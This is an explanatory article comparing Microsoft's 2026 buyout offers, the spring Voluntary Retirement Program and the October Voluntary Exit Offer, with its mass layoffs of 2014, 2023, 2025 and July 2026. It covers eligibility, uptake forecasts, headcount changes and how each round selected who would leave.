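# Microsoft's 2026 Voluntary Exit Offer compared with its earlier mass layoffs

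## Microsoft's job cuts from 2014 to 2026

Microsoft had about 223,000 employees at the end of June 2026. On 26 October 2026 it offered roughly 60,000 of them pay and benefits if they chose to leave, under a scheme called the Voluntary Exit Offer. Before 2026, the company had made its large workforce reductions through layoffs, which employees could not decline. *Microsoft's 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers* (John, 2026) lists three rounds of these layoffs: about 18,000 jobs in July 2014, 10,000 in January 2023 and about 15,000 over the course of 2025.

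### Terms

A layoff is a dismissal for business reasons, such as falling demand or the closure of a product line, rather than for misconduct. In a buyout, the employer offers a group of employees money and benefits to leave, and only those who accept do so. The employees who receive the offer are the eligible pool, and uptake is the share of the pool that accepts.

Severance is the pay and benefits an employee receives when a job ends, usually increasing with length of service. Microsoft's standard package varies by country. According to OPB's *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to a quarter of its workforce* (2026), it typically includes base pay for a period that depends on tenure, along with stock, health care and career planning help. People who take a buyout can also receive severance, so receiving it does not necessarily mean that someone was laid off.

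Stock vesting is the schedule on which shares granted to an employee become the employee's own. Technology companies often pay part of a salary package in shares that vest over several years, and employees who resign normally lose any unvested shares. A departure package that lets vesting continue for some months can therefore be worth much more than its cash payment.

Microsoft also assigns its staff numbered internal levels, with entry-level professional jobs starting at 59. Stan (2026) reports in *Microsoft buyouts* that level 70, the upper limit for the October offer, includes general managers and some employees with vice president titles, but no corporate vice presidents.

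### The layoffs of 2014, 2023 and 2025

Microsoft's announced layoff figures count jobs the company has decided to end, while its buyout figures count people who can decline the offer. Microsoft expects fewer than one in twenty of the 60,000 people offered a buyout to accept.

| Announced | Method | Jobs to be cut | People eligible for an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2014 | Layoff | Up to 18,000 | – |
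| 18 January 2023 | Layoff | 10,000 | – |
| 2025, mostly May and July | Layoffs | About 15,000 | – |
| 23 April 2026 | Voluntary Retirement Program (buyout) | – | About 8,750 |
| 6 July 2026 | Layoff | About 4,800 | – |
| 26 October 2026 | Voluntary Exit Offer (buyout) | – | About 60,000 |

The 2014 layoffs resulted largely from Microsoft's acquisition of Nokia's phone business, announced in September 2013. In July 2014, chief executive Satya Nadella told all employees in *Starting to Evolve Our Organization and Culture* that the company would cut up to 18,000 jobs within a year (Nadella, 2014). He expected about 12,500 of these to come from the Nokia unit, among both factory workers and professional staff, and some 5,500 from the rest of Microsoft. The company would start cutting the first 13,000 positions immediately, and Nadella expected to notify the vast majority of those affected within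 six months.

Nadella gave two reasons for the cuts. The first was the integration of Nokia, which was meant to deliver the savings Microsoft had committed to when it announced the purchase and to align the phone range with Microsoft's strategy. For instance, some Nokia X designs would become Lumia phones running Windows. The second reason was "work simplification" across Microsoft. Nadella wanted fewer layers of management, more people reporting to each manager, and new expectations of each engineering discipline. The changes would also affect outside vendors' staff.

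Petri (2014), a site for IT professionals, called the 2014 round the biggest layoff in Microsoft's history, well above the 5,000 to 6,000 people laid off in 2009. Nadella gave 18,000 as the maximum number of cuts in his memo, but later accounts tend to repeat it as the number of people who left. He also wrote that Microsoft was adding roles in other areas, so even the full 18,000 would not have been the net change in the workforce.

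Microsoft made smaller cuts in July and October 2022. After the July cuts, the company said it would continue to increase headcount, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. On 18 January 2023, Nadella (2023) announced the next large round in *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity*. Microsoft would cut 10,000 jobs by the end of March, when its fiscal third quarter ended.

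This time Nadella attributed the layoffs to changing demand. Customers had accelerated their spending on digital services during the pandemic and were now trying to "do more with less", while parts of the world were in recession or expecting one. He also wrote that advances in AI were bringing about the next major wave of computing. He said Microsoft would bring its costs into line with its revenue and move money and people toward areas of long-term growth, which the memo did not list. In a regulatory filing quoted by the German broadcaster DW (2023), Microsoft similarly attributed the layoffs to "macroeconomic conditions and changing customer priorities".

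Neither explanation includes Microsoft's rapid hiring, which outsiders usually cite as background. Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University whom John quotes, puts the workforce at about 144,000 in 2019 and about 228,000 by 2024. Growth on that scale makes it plausible that Microsoft had hired for demand that did not last, but this is an inference from the headcount, not a reason Nadella gave. Other technology companies were cutting jobs in the same weeks, including Amazon, with 18,000 layoffs, and Salesforce, with a tenth of its staff. These cuts fit Nadella's account of a general slowdown and overhiring across the industry equally well.

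*Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut 6,000 jobs in May 2025 and 9,000 in July. Smaller rounds brought the year's total above 15,000, which Fortune (2025) called Microsoft's largest reduction since 2014.

Microsoft could not blame weak demand again, because it was making record profits. In a memo to staff on 24 July 2025, Nadella wrote of an "enigma of success". Fortune described the memo as addressing continued job cuts at a company that was earning more than ever and investing boldly in AI. Microsoft now justified the cuts by changes in its business rather than a lack of demand. Employees may find that reason harder to accept than a recession, and it has no obvious end date.

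The layoffs shrank Microsoft less than their size suggests. Millward reports that the workforce fell by only 5,000 in the year to June 2026, which included the 9,000 job cuts of July 2025. As Phillips put it, "they have been hiring while they have been laying people off". Through these years Microsoft used layoffs at least partly to change the mix of its staff, and it later described its buyout in similar terms.

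### Two buyouts and a layoff in 2026

Buyouts were unusual for a company like Microsoft. GeekWire noted in the spring of 2026 that technology companies have mostly managed headcount through layoffs, stricter performance reviews and orders to return to the office. Microsoft itself had started requiring Seattle-area staff to come in three days a week that February.

On 23 April 2026 Microsoft announced the Voluntary Retirement Program for US employees at level 67 or below whose age and years of service added up to at least 70. About 8,750 people were eligible. In a memo to staff, Amy Coleman, the chief people officer, presented it as a one-time program for long-serving employees, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Offers First-Ever Retirement Buyouts to Thousands of Employees*. On an earnings call a few days later, Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, disclosed the program's expected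 cost. She also said that headcount had fallen over the past year and would keep falling in fiscal 2027, which begins in July 2026.

Layoffs resumed less than eleven weeks after the program's announcement. On 6 July Coleman, in *The latest in our company transformation*, told employees that Microsoft was eliminating around 4,800 roles, mostly in Xbox and in the commercial organization, which serves business customers. Coleman, who had promised on taking the job to explain the "why" of such decisions, said that technology, customers' needs and the industry's business models were changing, and that Microsoft's work had to change with them. The commercial cuts accompanied a plan to place engineers alongside customers. The Xbox cuts were part of a restructuring that would also put four game studios under new management.

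Coleman wrote in the memo that the roles "are not being replaced by AI", although AI could now automate some everyday tasks and was changing how people work. These statements are compatible, since a company can cut a team because its priorities have shifted, and AI may have caused that shift. But readers can't tell from them how much of the reduction AI accounts for.

Microsoft first publicly connected the two methods in the July memo. Coleman listed the retirement program, which more than 30 percent of the eligible pool had accepted, among the company's efforts to reduce the need for layoffs, along with moving staff into different jobs. More than 4,000 people had changed roles inside Microsoft over the past year. Coleman wrote that the company would "continue exploring similar approaches" and warned of more changes ahead in other parts of the business. Millward cites reporting by GeekWire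 that the retirements reduced the number of layoffs. That is plausible, since around 3,000 people took the program, but Coleman's memo contains no estimate of how many layoffs it prevented.

The Voluntary Exit Offer followed on 26 October, when Coleman announced it in a memo to employees that Microsoft published on its blog the same day. Eligible staff in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India have until early December to decide, and those who accept will leave on 31 December. In the text that Windows Central's *Microsoft extends voluntary exit program to 60,000 employees* reproduced, Coleman said the offer would give employees who were already thinking about leaving "a new choice to make that transition now with support" and give participating organizations "another way to adapt their workforce to changing needs".

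OPB correctly reported that Coleman sent the memo but, in the same article, mistakenly credited its quotations to "Hood". The mistake is understandable because both executives are named Amy and both wrote to staff that week. In her own memo, sent two days after Coleman's with the company's quarterly results, Hood predicted that "very few people" would take the offer.

Microsoft denied that the offer was a downsizing measure. A spokesperson told Fortune that the aim was to have "the right talent in the right places", and a spokesperson told OPB that AI was not driving the buyouts. Coleman's October memo did not mention AI. Analysts at the investment bank KeyBanc, whose note Millward cites, saw the offer as a way to protect profit margins as the cost of AI infrastructure rises. Hood's spring forecast gives that view some support, since the offer falls within the fiscal year in which Hood expected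 headcount to drop. But Microsoft may want both a somewhat smaller workforce and a different mix of employees, and the offer could serve both aims.

Windows Central raised the possibility that layoffs would follow, as they had in July after the April program. Large companies often offer voluntary exits before dismissing anyone. However, Microsoft has only one earlier example of this sequence, and Coleman's memo did not mention layoffs.

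### What was "new for us"

In October, Coleman wrote that the Voluntary Exit Offer was "new for us" and that the company would learn from it. Microsoft had already tried a buyout six months earlier, in the spring, through a retirement program. Coleman wrote that the new offer "builds on what we learned earlier this year" from that program.

The retirement program has the better claim to being Microsoft's first buyout. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft's first voluntary retirement offer*, described it as the first of its kind in the company's 51 years. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026) more narrowly cites a person familiar with the planning as saying that Microsoft had never done buyouts "of this scale", which does not rule out smaller ones in individual teams or countries. The program was still Microsoft's first company-wide buyout, even though only US staff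 could apply.

Unlike the spring program, the October offer has no age or tenure requirement, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft makes new 'voluntary exit' offer* on the day of the announcement. It is open to employees in four countries rather than one and extends three levels higher up the company. The eligible pool is nearly seven times as large.

For a comparison with layoffs, the most important change is that Microsoft dropped the age and service rule. Microsoft could present the spring retirement program as a send-off for people near the end of their careers, and many who took it might have retired within a few years anyway. The October offer is open to a 26-year-old engineer who joined last year, provided the engineer's team takes part. An engineer like that who declines could have a normal career at Microsoft, or possibly be laid off later. The Voluntary Exit Offer is therefore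 much closer in purpose to the layoffs of 2014, 2023 and 2025 than the retirement program was. Its terms are also closer to those of a layoff, since Microsoft matched them to its standard severance, which is less than it paid in the spring.

The word "us" in Coleman's sentence also matters because the method was not new to the industry. Google had offered a voluntary exit program to staff in several teams, including the unit that runs its search, advertising and commerce businesses (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft's spokesperson based a forecast of low uptake on the record of such programs at other companies.

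In April, Microsoft called the retirement program a one-time offer. The company has not offered the same terms again, but by October it had made a second buyout offer to a far larger group.

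## How the number of departures is set

In a layoff, Microsoft decides how many jobs to cut and then which ones, so it knows roughly how many people will leave before it announces the layoff. In a buyout, it decides who receives an offer and on what terms, but it can only forecast how many people will accept.

### Fixing a total or fixing a pool

Microsoft followed the usual order for a layoff in 2014. Nadella started with a total and divided it between the Nokia phone unit and the rest of the company. In January 2023 he again announced a total, and a date by which Microsoft would reach it.

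A company can still change the total before announcing it. Barth (2026), in the trade site Recruiting News Network, relays a Business Insider report that Microsoft planned to cut about 2.5 percent of its roughly 220,000 employees in July 2026. That would have been around 5,500 jobs, but Coleman announced about 4,800. Microsoft may have trimmed its list late, or Business Insider's sources may have had only a rounded figure. The number of jobs eliminated can also exceed the number of people who leave the company, because some employees find another job there. According to Coleman, Microsoft moved 500 people into new roles that month.

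For the October buyout, Microsoft chose which teams, countries and levels would take part, which gave it an eligible pool of about 60,000. It set the terms at the level of its standard severance and gave employees until December to answer. Each employee then decides separately. The number of departures is the size of the pool multiplied by the uptake:

departures = eligible pool × uptake

With 60,000 people in the pool, each percentage point of uptake means 600 departures. In the spring, when about 8,750 people were eligible, a percentage point meant fewer than 90. The same forecasting error would therefore produce almost seven times as many unplanned departures in October as in April.

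Microsoft can influence how many employees accept the offer, but it can't set the number. A larger payment should lead more people to accept, and so should a widespread fear of layoffs. If too few people accept, an employer can repeat the offer, improve it or resort to layoffs. If too many accept, it may lose staff it needed, so some employers reserve the right to turn volunteers down.

### Each round as a share of the workforce

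Microsoft publishes a count of its full-time employees as of 30 June each year. The table compares each round with the closest count that was available or about to appear when Microsoft announced the round. The layoff figures are announced job cuts, the spring figure is an estimate of acceptances, and the October figure is a forecast.

| Round | Jobs cut or people expected to leave | Workforce | Share of workforce |
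|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014, layoff | Up to 18,000 | 128,000 (June 2014) | 14.1% |
| January 2023, layoff | 10,000 | 221,000 (June 2022) | 4.5% |
| 2025, layoffs | About 15,000 | 228,000 (June 2025) | 6.6% |
| Spring 2026, Voluntary Retirement Program | About 2,600–3,000 | 228,000 (June 2025) | 1.1–1.3% |
| July 2026, layoff | About 4,800 | 223,000 (June 2026) | 2.2% |
| October 2026, Voluntary Exit Offer | 1,800–3,000 (forecast) | 223,000 (June 2026) | 0.8–1.3% |

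The 2014 round was by far the largest relative to the company's size, but the Nokia purchase accounts for much of that. In its 2014 annual report, Microsoft counted about 25,000 people who had joined with the phone business that April. It linked 12,500 of the planned cuts to the acquisition, equal to about half that number. The other 5,500 cuts came to about 5 percent of the remaining 103,000 employees. Outside the phone business, the 2014 layoffs therefore affected about the same share of staff as those of January 2023 and a somewhat smaller share than those of 2025.

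Microsoft's last employee count before the January 2023 layoffs was 221,000, published in its 2022 annual report (Microsoft, 2022). GeekWire reported a count of 228,000 for June 2025. Most of that year's cuts came in May and July, just before and after that count. Using the 2024 count instead would make little difference, because the economist Joseph Phillips also puts it at about 228,000.

Microsoft reported 223,000 employees for June 2026 in its latest annual report. Coleman put the July 2026 layoffs at about 2.1 percent of the workforce, slightly below the share in the table. Rounding can explain the difference, because the actual number of layoffs may be a few dozen below the reported "around 4,800".

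The number of spring departures is uncertain because the size of the eligible pool is an estimate. Microsoft said that more than 30 percent of eligible employees took the retirement program. Bloomberg learned from a person familiar with the planning that about 7 percent of US employees would qualify, and applied that share to a US workforce of 125,000 to get 8,750. *Microsoft Workforce Buyouts Amid Record Revenue* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the technology commentator Dare Obasanjo, who took 30 percent of 8,750 to get 2,625 departures. Millward puts the number at around 3,000, which would require an uptake of about 34 percent, and both numbers fit Microsoft's "more than 30 percent".

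### The October forecast

A Microsoft spokesperson told John that similar voluntary programs across the industry have an uptake of around 3 to 5 percent, and that Microsoft expected less than 5 percent. Applied to 60,000 people, the industry range gives 1,800 to 3,000 departures, or at most about 1.3 percent of the workforce. Microsoft's own forecast sets only the upper limit. *Microsoft offers exit packages to 60,000 employees* (Devadasan, 2026), published on 4 December, gave only that forecast for uptake. Employees reportedly have until 9 December to decide, and the actual uptake is unknown.

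If Microsoft is right, fewer people will leave through the October offer than in any of the layoffs in the table, even though many employees are eligible. The share of eligible employees who accept would have to reach 8 percent to match the July 2026 layoffs, about 17 percent to match those of January 2023 and 25 percent to match those of 2025.

Millward, reporting for the trade publication CRN on the day of the announcement, wrote that a much higher number, 18,000 people, would leave if the October offer had the same uptake as the spring program, about 30 percent. That is 8 percent of the workforce and, by coincidence, the maximum number of layoffs Nadella announced in 2014. Millward did not predict that this would happen.

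The assumption is weak because the two offers went to very different people. The age and service rule limited the spring offer to people such as a 52-year-old with 18 years at the company, and many of them could realistically retire, while much of the October pool would need another job. The spring terms were also more generous. Bishop reported on 26 October that Microsoft expected a much smaller share of people to accept than in the spring.

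The spring program has also reduced the likely demand for the October offer. Around 6,000 eligible employees turned down the spring offer. Those now in the October pool have already refused better terms, and most probably still have the same reasons for staying.

Even if the October pool included a sizable group of people willing to leave, the total would not come close to 18,000. Suppose that 5,000 of the 60,000 people in the pool accept at the spring rate of 30 percent and the other 55,000 accept at 3 percent. Then 1,500 people would leave from the first group and 1,650 from the second, for a total of 3,150, or just over 5 percent of the pool. These proportions are invented, but for 18,000 people to leave, mid-career employees would have to accept about as readily as people close to retirement did.

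Even so, Microsoft may not be able to forecast uptake precisely. Millward notes that the company acknowledged lower-than-expected expenses for the retirement program in its July results. Either fewer people accepted than Microsoft had planned for, or those who did cost less on average. If fewer accepted, Microsoft overestimated uptake even in a small and unusually well-defined group. A similar mistake in October could go in either direction. If 8 percent accepted instead of 5, another 1,800 people would leave.

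### Is 3 to 5 percent normal?

The spokesperson did not name the "similar voluntary programs" behind the industry figure. Google is the obvious candidate, since it offered voluntary exits to one group of teams after another during 2025. Its executives reportedly told staff that August that between 3 and 5 percent of employees in those teams had accepted, the same range as Microsoft's. The match supports the spokesperson's claim, but it is weaker evidence if the claim was based on Google's programs.

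In January 2025 the US government made a voluntary exit offer to most federal civilian employees. Those who accepted this "deferred resignation" could stop working and stay on the payroll until the end of September. About 75,000 people accepted by the February deadline, a little over 3 percent of a civilian workforce of roughly 2.3 million. The share of eligible employees who accepted was somewhat higher, because the government exempted some jobs. White House officials had expected 5 to 10 percent to accept.

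Federal agencies made further offers in the spring while they were preparing layoffs. By the summer, more than 150,000 employees had accepted, or over 6 percent of the workforce. Some may have needed more time to decide, and many had seen that refusing might not save their jobs.

An uptake of 3 to 5 percent is a reasonable expectation for a first offer to a broad group of employees, but it is a poor guide once those employees expect layoffs. Microsoft's October offer falls between these two cases. It is the first that most of the 60,000 employees have received, and the company has not announced layoffs to follow it. But the same employees saw Microsoft announce 4,800 job cuts less than eleven weeks after its last buyout. An uptake somewhat above 5 percent would not be surprising, although nothing in these comparisons suggests 30 percent.

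The comparisons are imperfect. Federal employees have different pensions, pay and job security from software engineers, and the government offered months of paid leave instead of severance based on length of service. Google's teams are much more like Microsoft's, but Google made its offers before most of the AI-related job cuts of 2026. A programmer who expected to find work easily in early 2025 may be less confident now.

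### People who would have left anyway

Some employees who accept the October offer would have resigned without it, so the offer causes fewer departures than the number of acceptances. This overlap is part of the design, since Coleman addressed the offer to people who were already considering a future outside Microsoft.

An employment lawyer told Fortune in April that buyouts can appeal to employees looking for a change, to people who think they can get another good job, and to under-performers afraid of being fired. Many people in the first two groups were likely to resign anyway. People in the third group might have stayed until Microsoft dismissed them, so a buyout could lead them to leave sooner and without being dismissed.

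If 3,000 people accepted and 1,000 of them would have resigned during 2027 anyway, Microsoft would end that year with 2,000 fewer of its current employees than if it had made no offer. It would also have paid 1,000 people who would have left without payment. The number who would have left anyway could be larger. If 5 percent of the eligible pool normally resigned in a year, that would be 3,000 people, which is the most Microsoft expects to accept.

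Tsai quotes a forum comment by a former level 63 employee who resigned in June after eight years at Microsoft, frustrated by constant reorganizations and a lack of suitable work. By their own account, they did very little in their last six months. They thought that if they had stayed, Microsoft would have laid them off soon, or they might have lasted until the buyout. If they had still been there in October, on a participating team, Microsoft would have paid for a departure that it got in June without an offer. One comment can't show how common such cases are.

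A buyout also changes when people leave. Someone who planned to resign in November now has a reason to wait until 31 December and collect the package. Microsoft may see unusually few resignations in the last weeks of 2026, a jump in departures at the end of the year, and few resignations again in early 2027, because many of the people likely to resign will already have left. A headcount taken in January would make the offer look more effective than one taken a year later.

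Layoffs also include some people who were about to quit. Their share is probably smaller than in a voluntary exit offer, because the company chooses which jobs to cut and has little reason to target employees who are already looking elsewhere.

In July Coleman announced that Microsoft was eliminating roles. An employee who accepts a buyout, by contrast, leaves a role that Microsoft can abolish, fill from inside the company or fill with a new hire. If the company refilled half of 3,000 vacated jobs from outside, its workforce would shrink by only 1,500. The spokesperson said Microsoft aims to have the right people in the right places, which suggests that it will refill at least some of the vacated jobs.

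### Announced cuts and net change

Hiring has had the same effect on Microsoft's layoffs. The company had about 128,000 employees in June 2014, just before it announced up to 18,000 job cuts. By 2019, according to Phillips, it had about 144,000. The workforce then grew by more than half to about 228,000 in 2024, was still at that level in June 2025, and fell to 223,000 in June 2026. Phillips counts about 20,000 announced layoffs since 2024, several times the fall in headcount over the same period.

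Microsoft announced about 25,000 layoffs in the large rounds of 2023 and 2025, yet it had 2,000 more employees in June 2026 than in June 2022. Some of the new employees came through acquisitions, such as that of the game publisher Activision Blizzard in October 2023, so the increase was not due to ordinary recruitment alone.

The mix of staff changed more than the total. Sales and marketing shrank from 47,000 to 43,000 people between the two annual reports, and general administration from 16,000 to 14,000. Research and development grew from 73,000 to 77,000. Operations, which includes data centers, product support and consulting, grew from 85,000 to 89,000. This fits Microsoft's explanation that it has been moving people toward different work, although acquisitions may explain part of the growth in research and development.

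In the year to June 2026, hiring no longer made up for departures. The workforce fell for the first time in a decade, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Revenue Rose 18% as Fiscal 2026 Workforce Fell by 5,000* (2026). Research and development had about 4,000 fewer employees than at its 2024 peak, so the decline had reached engineers as well. Most of the overall workforce decline was in the US, where the number of employees fell from 125,000 to 121,000, while the workforce in other countries fell by about 1,000.

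Even in that year Microsoft took on thousands of people. It started with 228,000 employees, and the 9,000 layoffs it announced in July 2025 would alone have left 219,000. To finish with 223,000, it had to add about 4,000 people and also replace everyone who resigned, retired or lost a job in one of the smaller rounds of layoffs.

The June 2026 count predates the 4,800 job cuts of July, so the workforce in October was probably smaller than 223,000. Phillips puts it closer to 220,000. The exact figure barely affects the forecast for the October offer, since 3,000 departures would be about 1.4 percent of either 220,000 or 218,000 employees. The July cuts matter more for interpreting the June 2027 count. If that count is 5,000 below the June 2026 one, the July layoffs could account for almost all of the fall, even if thousands of people accept the October offer and Microsoft replaces them.

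### Did the spring retirements reduce the July layoffs?

Barth, citing Business Insider, writes that the retirement program was part of the reason the July 2026 layoffs were smaller than those of July 2025, when Microsoft cut nearly 4 percent of its workforce. GeekWire's reporting and Coleman's July memo also suggest this, but none of the three gave a number of layoffs avoided.

Microsoft cut 9,000 jobs in July 2025 and about 4,800 in July 2026, a difference of about 4,200. Between 2,600 and 3,000 people retired through the program. If every retirement had prevented one layoff, the program would explain about 62 to 71 percent of the difference, which is a rough upper limit. This is consistent with Business Insider's claim that the program was one of several reasons for the smaller layoff.

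The true effect was probably smaller. There is no evidence that Microsoft would have cut 9,000 jobs again in 2026 without the program, so the retirements may explain little of the difference between the two years. The retirees also may not have worked in the teams Microsoft wanted to shrink. The spring offer went only to US employees, and Barth notes that it excluded staff on sales incentive plans. Yet Microsoft cut sales jobs in July, along with jobs in consulting and Xbox, and a retirement in the Windows team would not by itself save a salesperson's job.

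It could still save that salesperson from dismissal if Microsoft had a suitable vacancy. Retirements create openings, and the company was already moving staff into different jobs. They also lower the wage bill, which would reduce the pressure for layoffs anywhere in the company if Microsoft was trying to reach a spending target. Both effects are plausible, but to measure them, outsiders would need to know how many job cuts Microsoft had planned before the retirees answered.

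## Who is selected to leave

In its layoffs, Microsoft chose which parts of the company would shrink and which employees would lose their jobs, but in its two buyouts it chose only who would receive an offer. It based eligibility for the spring offer on age and years of service. For the October offer, it let the head of each organization decide whether that organization would take part.

Moran, an employment lawyer, told Fortune in April that a layoff can require an employer to evaluate each employee's skills and performance to avoid the risk of lawsuits. An employer that offers a buyout can skip that step. Individual evaluations also matter less when a company closes a whole site or product, as Microsoft has often done.

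### Phones, managers and testers in 2014

The phone business bought from Nokia accounted for 12,500 of the 18,000 planned job cuts, or about 69 percent. On the day of the announcement, Stephen Elop, a former Nokia chief executive who ran Microsoft's devices group, told staff that Microsoft would concentrate phone engineering in Salo and Tampere in Finland, wind it down in Oulu and reduce it in Beijing and San Diego. Microsoft would make most of its phones in Hanoi and gradually leave its factory in Komárom, Hungary. Workers in Komárom lost their jobs because of where they worked, largely regardless of their performance.

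Nadella based the other 5,500 cuts partly on the hierarchy, because he wanted to remove layers of management. A department of 1,000 people needs 200 first-line managers if each supervises five people, but only 125 if each supervises eight. It may then need fewer senior managers too.

Shortly before the 2014 layoffs, Nadella told Bloomberg that it often made sense for programmers to test and fix their own software instead of relying on separate testers. Microsoft then cut many testing jobs. In September 2014, it laid off another 2,100 people under the same plan and closed its research lab in Silicon Valley.

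### Hardware and mixed reality in 2023

In his January 2023 memo, Nadella didn't name the teams that would lose jobs, but he listed changes to the hardware range among the plan's costs. Bloomberg reported cuts in the groups behind Surface computers, Xbox and HoloLens, a headset that overlays digital images on the wearer's surroundings. Congress had recently denied the US Army funding for more combat goggles based on HoloLens, so Microsoft had less work for that team.

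Microsoft also closed AltspaceVR, a virtual-reality meeting platform it had bought in 2017. In games, it cut jobs at Bethesda and at 343 Industries, the studio that then made the Halo series.

In the memo, Nadella was most enthusiastic about AI, but working in AI did not guarantee anyone's job. The technology newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The separate office that writes those principles remained. Microsoft was expanding its AI business when it cut the team, which is useful context for the October 2026 offer to Copilot staff.

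### Low performers, engineers and sales staff in 2025

Microsoft began 2025 by dismissing people for poor performance. Business Insider reported in January that this affected less than 1 percent of employees, and later put the number at about 2,000. Managers judged each person's work, so these dismissals depended more on the individual than any other selection Microsoft made in these years. They were not layoffs and are not counted in the year's total of about 15,000 job cuts, nearly all of which came in May and July.

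That April, according to Business Insider, Microsoft started giving some low performers a choice between a formal improvement plan and a payment to leave. This was a small voluntary exit scheme, a year before the company's first large buyout, but managers chose who could use it based on poor performance. Performance plays no part in eligibility for the October 2026 offer.

Microsoft gave a different reason for laying off 6,000 people in May 2025. It said it was reducing layers and employing fewer managers, as Amy Hood had told investors in April. Yet software engineers were the largest group in the company's layoff notice to Washington state, which covered 1,985 people. Bloomberg found that engineers held more than 40 percent of the jobs listed, while few were in sales or marketing.

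This share does not prove that Microsoft singled out engineers. More than a third of the company's staff worldwide work in research and development, and the proportion is probably higher around the Redmond headquarters, so any broad layoff there would affect many programmers. Some of the engineers may also have been managers. Still, Business Insider had reported in April that some Microsoft leaders wanted more programmers per product manager, which suggested that programmers would be safer than they were.

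Sales staff fared worse in July, when Microsoft cut about 9,000 jobs. Fortune (2025) reported that the layoffs affected several teams around the world, including sales. According to Business Insider, Microsoft planned to replace some traditional salespeople with "solutions engineers", who could explain and demonstrate its AI products. Salespeople who were good at their jobs could therefore still lose them because Microsoft wanted a different job done.

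Phil Spencer, then head of Xbox, told staff that month that the games business would "follow Microsoft's lead in removing layers of management". Xbox also canceled the games *Perfect Dark* and *Everwild* and closed The Initiative, the studio set up to make *Perfect Dark*. Spencer's reason explains only some of the Xbox cuts, because closing the studio also affected programmers who, like the factory workers in Komárom, were not managers.

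Based on the Washington notices, the two rounds appear to have differed by location as well as by job. The May notice listed 1,985 people, about a third of that round. Fortune counted 830 employees tied to the Redmond headquarters in the first July notice, or about 9 percent of the July cuts. Microsoft's salespeople and game studios are spread across many countries, which would help explain the difference.

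### Xbox and the commercial organization in July 2026

Most of the July 2026 layoffs were in Xbox. MK (2026), in *Microsoft offers voluntary exit to 60,000 employees, no age or tenure bar*, reported that Xbox accounted for 3,200 of the about 4,800 jobs cut, and that it lost another 268 afterward. The other 1,600 or so original cuts were in the commercial organization and the rest of the company. Xbox had far fewer employees than the commercial organization, so its staff were much more likely to be laid off.

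Coleman linked the commercial cuts to the Frontier Company, a new division, announced the week before, that would place engineers alongside customers. This continued the 2025 shift from people who sell software to people who can help customers install and use it. Coleman wrote that engineering teams elsewhere would also change their structure and priorities, but did not say how many jobs they would lose.

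Microsoft moved four game studios to new management instead of closing them. Coleman presented this as a way to preserve their projects and intellectual property. It may also have saved some jobs, but Windows Central reported that Double Fine, a studio that split from Microsoft, had laid off staff to survive. Microsoft's total of 4,800 would not include job losses at a studio after it had left.

### Eligibility for the two buyouts

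Employees could check for themselves whether they met the main rules of the spring program. According to Durán in *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to US staff for the first time*, the program limited eligibility by level and by age plus service, and excluded anyone on a sales incentive plan, which ties part of an employee's pay to sales results.

| | Voluntary Retirement Program, spring 2026 | Voluntary Exit Offer, October 2026 |
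|---|---|---|
| Countries | US | US, UK, Canada and India |
| Highest level | 67 | 70 |
| Age and service | Total of at least 70 | No requirement |
| Sales staff | Not open to those on sales incentive plans | Sales organization not taking part |
| Choice of teams | Same rules across the company | Organization heads decide |

Each year at Microsoft raises an employee's total by two, one for age and one for service. Someone hired at 22 would qualify at 46, someone hired at 40 would qualify at 55, and someone hired at 55 would qualify at 62 and a half. The rule therefore favored people who had joined young and stayed, some of whom were well below the usual retirement age.

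Microsoft may have excluded people on sales incentive plans because of the timing, but timing alone probably doesn't explain both this exclusion and the sales organization's exclusion from the October offer. According to the Washington Examiner's *Microsoft offers early retirement buyout as company invests heavily in AI*, the program was due to take effect in the fiscal quarter ending on 30 June. That is the last quarter of Microsoft's financial year, when salespeople are trying to meet annual targets. Departures under the October offer, however, come halfway through the financial year.

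Microsoft dropped the age and service rule for its October offer. Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft offers buyouts to 60,000 employees, about a quarter of its staff* that performance was not a factor either. A highly rated engineer and one at risk of dismissal can both accept if they work for a participating team, and each decides whether to leave.

### How Microsoft chose teams in October

Microsoft dropped the personal criteria, but the offer was still not open to everyone. According to OPB, the head of each organization decided whether its staff would be eligible. Coleman wrote that participation depended on "each business's priorities, customer commitments and workforce needs". Those reasons could cover almost any decision, and Microsoft has not published a list of participating teams.

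Journalists have learned much of the list from people familiar with the offer. John cites a Reuters report that the offer covers AI experiences, Copilot (Microsoft's AI assistant), finance, human resources, Xbox, and Windows + Devices, which makes the Windows operating system and Surface computers. Stan, citing The Verge, adds CoreAI, which builds AI tools for software developers.

According to the same reports, the offer excludes security, marketing and the commercial business. MK also lists the discovery and quantum group, which works on quantum computing and AI for scientific research, as excluded. A Microsoft spokesperson said only that some data center, sales and marketing employees were not eligible. The accounts could both be right if, for example, the main marketing department is excluded but Xbox has its own marketing staff who are eligible.

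Neither list mentions LinkedIn or most of the engineers on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Microsoft told reporters that some engineering groups were not taking part, but the published lists don't identify all of them. The lists are therefore more reliable for the teams they name than for the company as a whole.

The choice of teams excluded far more people than the level limit did. Microsoft had about 121,000 US employees in June 2026, so about half of them would be ineligible even if all 60,000 people in the eligible pool worked in the US. The true share is higher because the pool includes people in three other countries. Few employees rank above level 70, so most of those left out must work in teams that are not participating, unless Microsoft applied other rules it has not made public.

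Two engineers with the same level, experience and performance rating can have different options because one works on Windows and the other on security. A layoff can also treat similar colleagues differently, but someone usually has to decide who goes. In October, an organization head could make thousands of people eligible without assessing any of them individually.

### Can Microsoft turn down a volunteer?

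No public source establishes whether Microsoft can refuse an eligible employee who accepts the offer. Kanchwala reported in *What Are The Details Of The Voluntary Exit Package Offered To Microsoft* that eligible employees would receive an email linking to their individual offer. Published accounts mention no further approval after an employee accepts. This suggests that acceptance is enough, but the individual offers could contain conditions that reporters left out.

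In the UK, one of the four countries in the October offer, an employer does not have to accept everyone who volunteers for redundancy. It can, for example, turn down a specialist whose work it still needs. If Microsoft has kept a similar right, managers could still select people individually, but only from those who had asked to leave.

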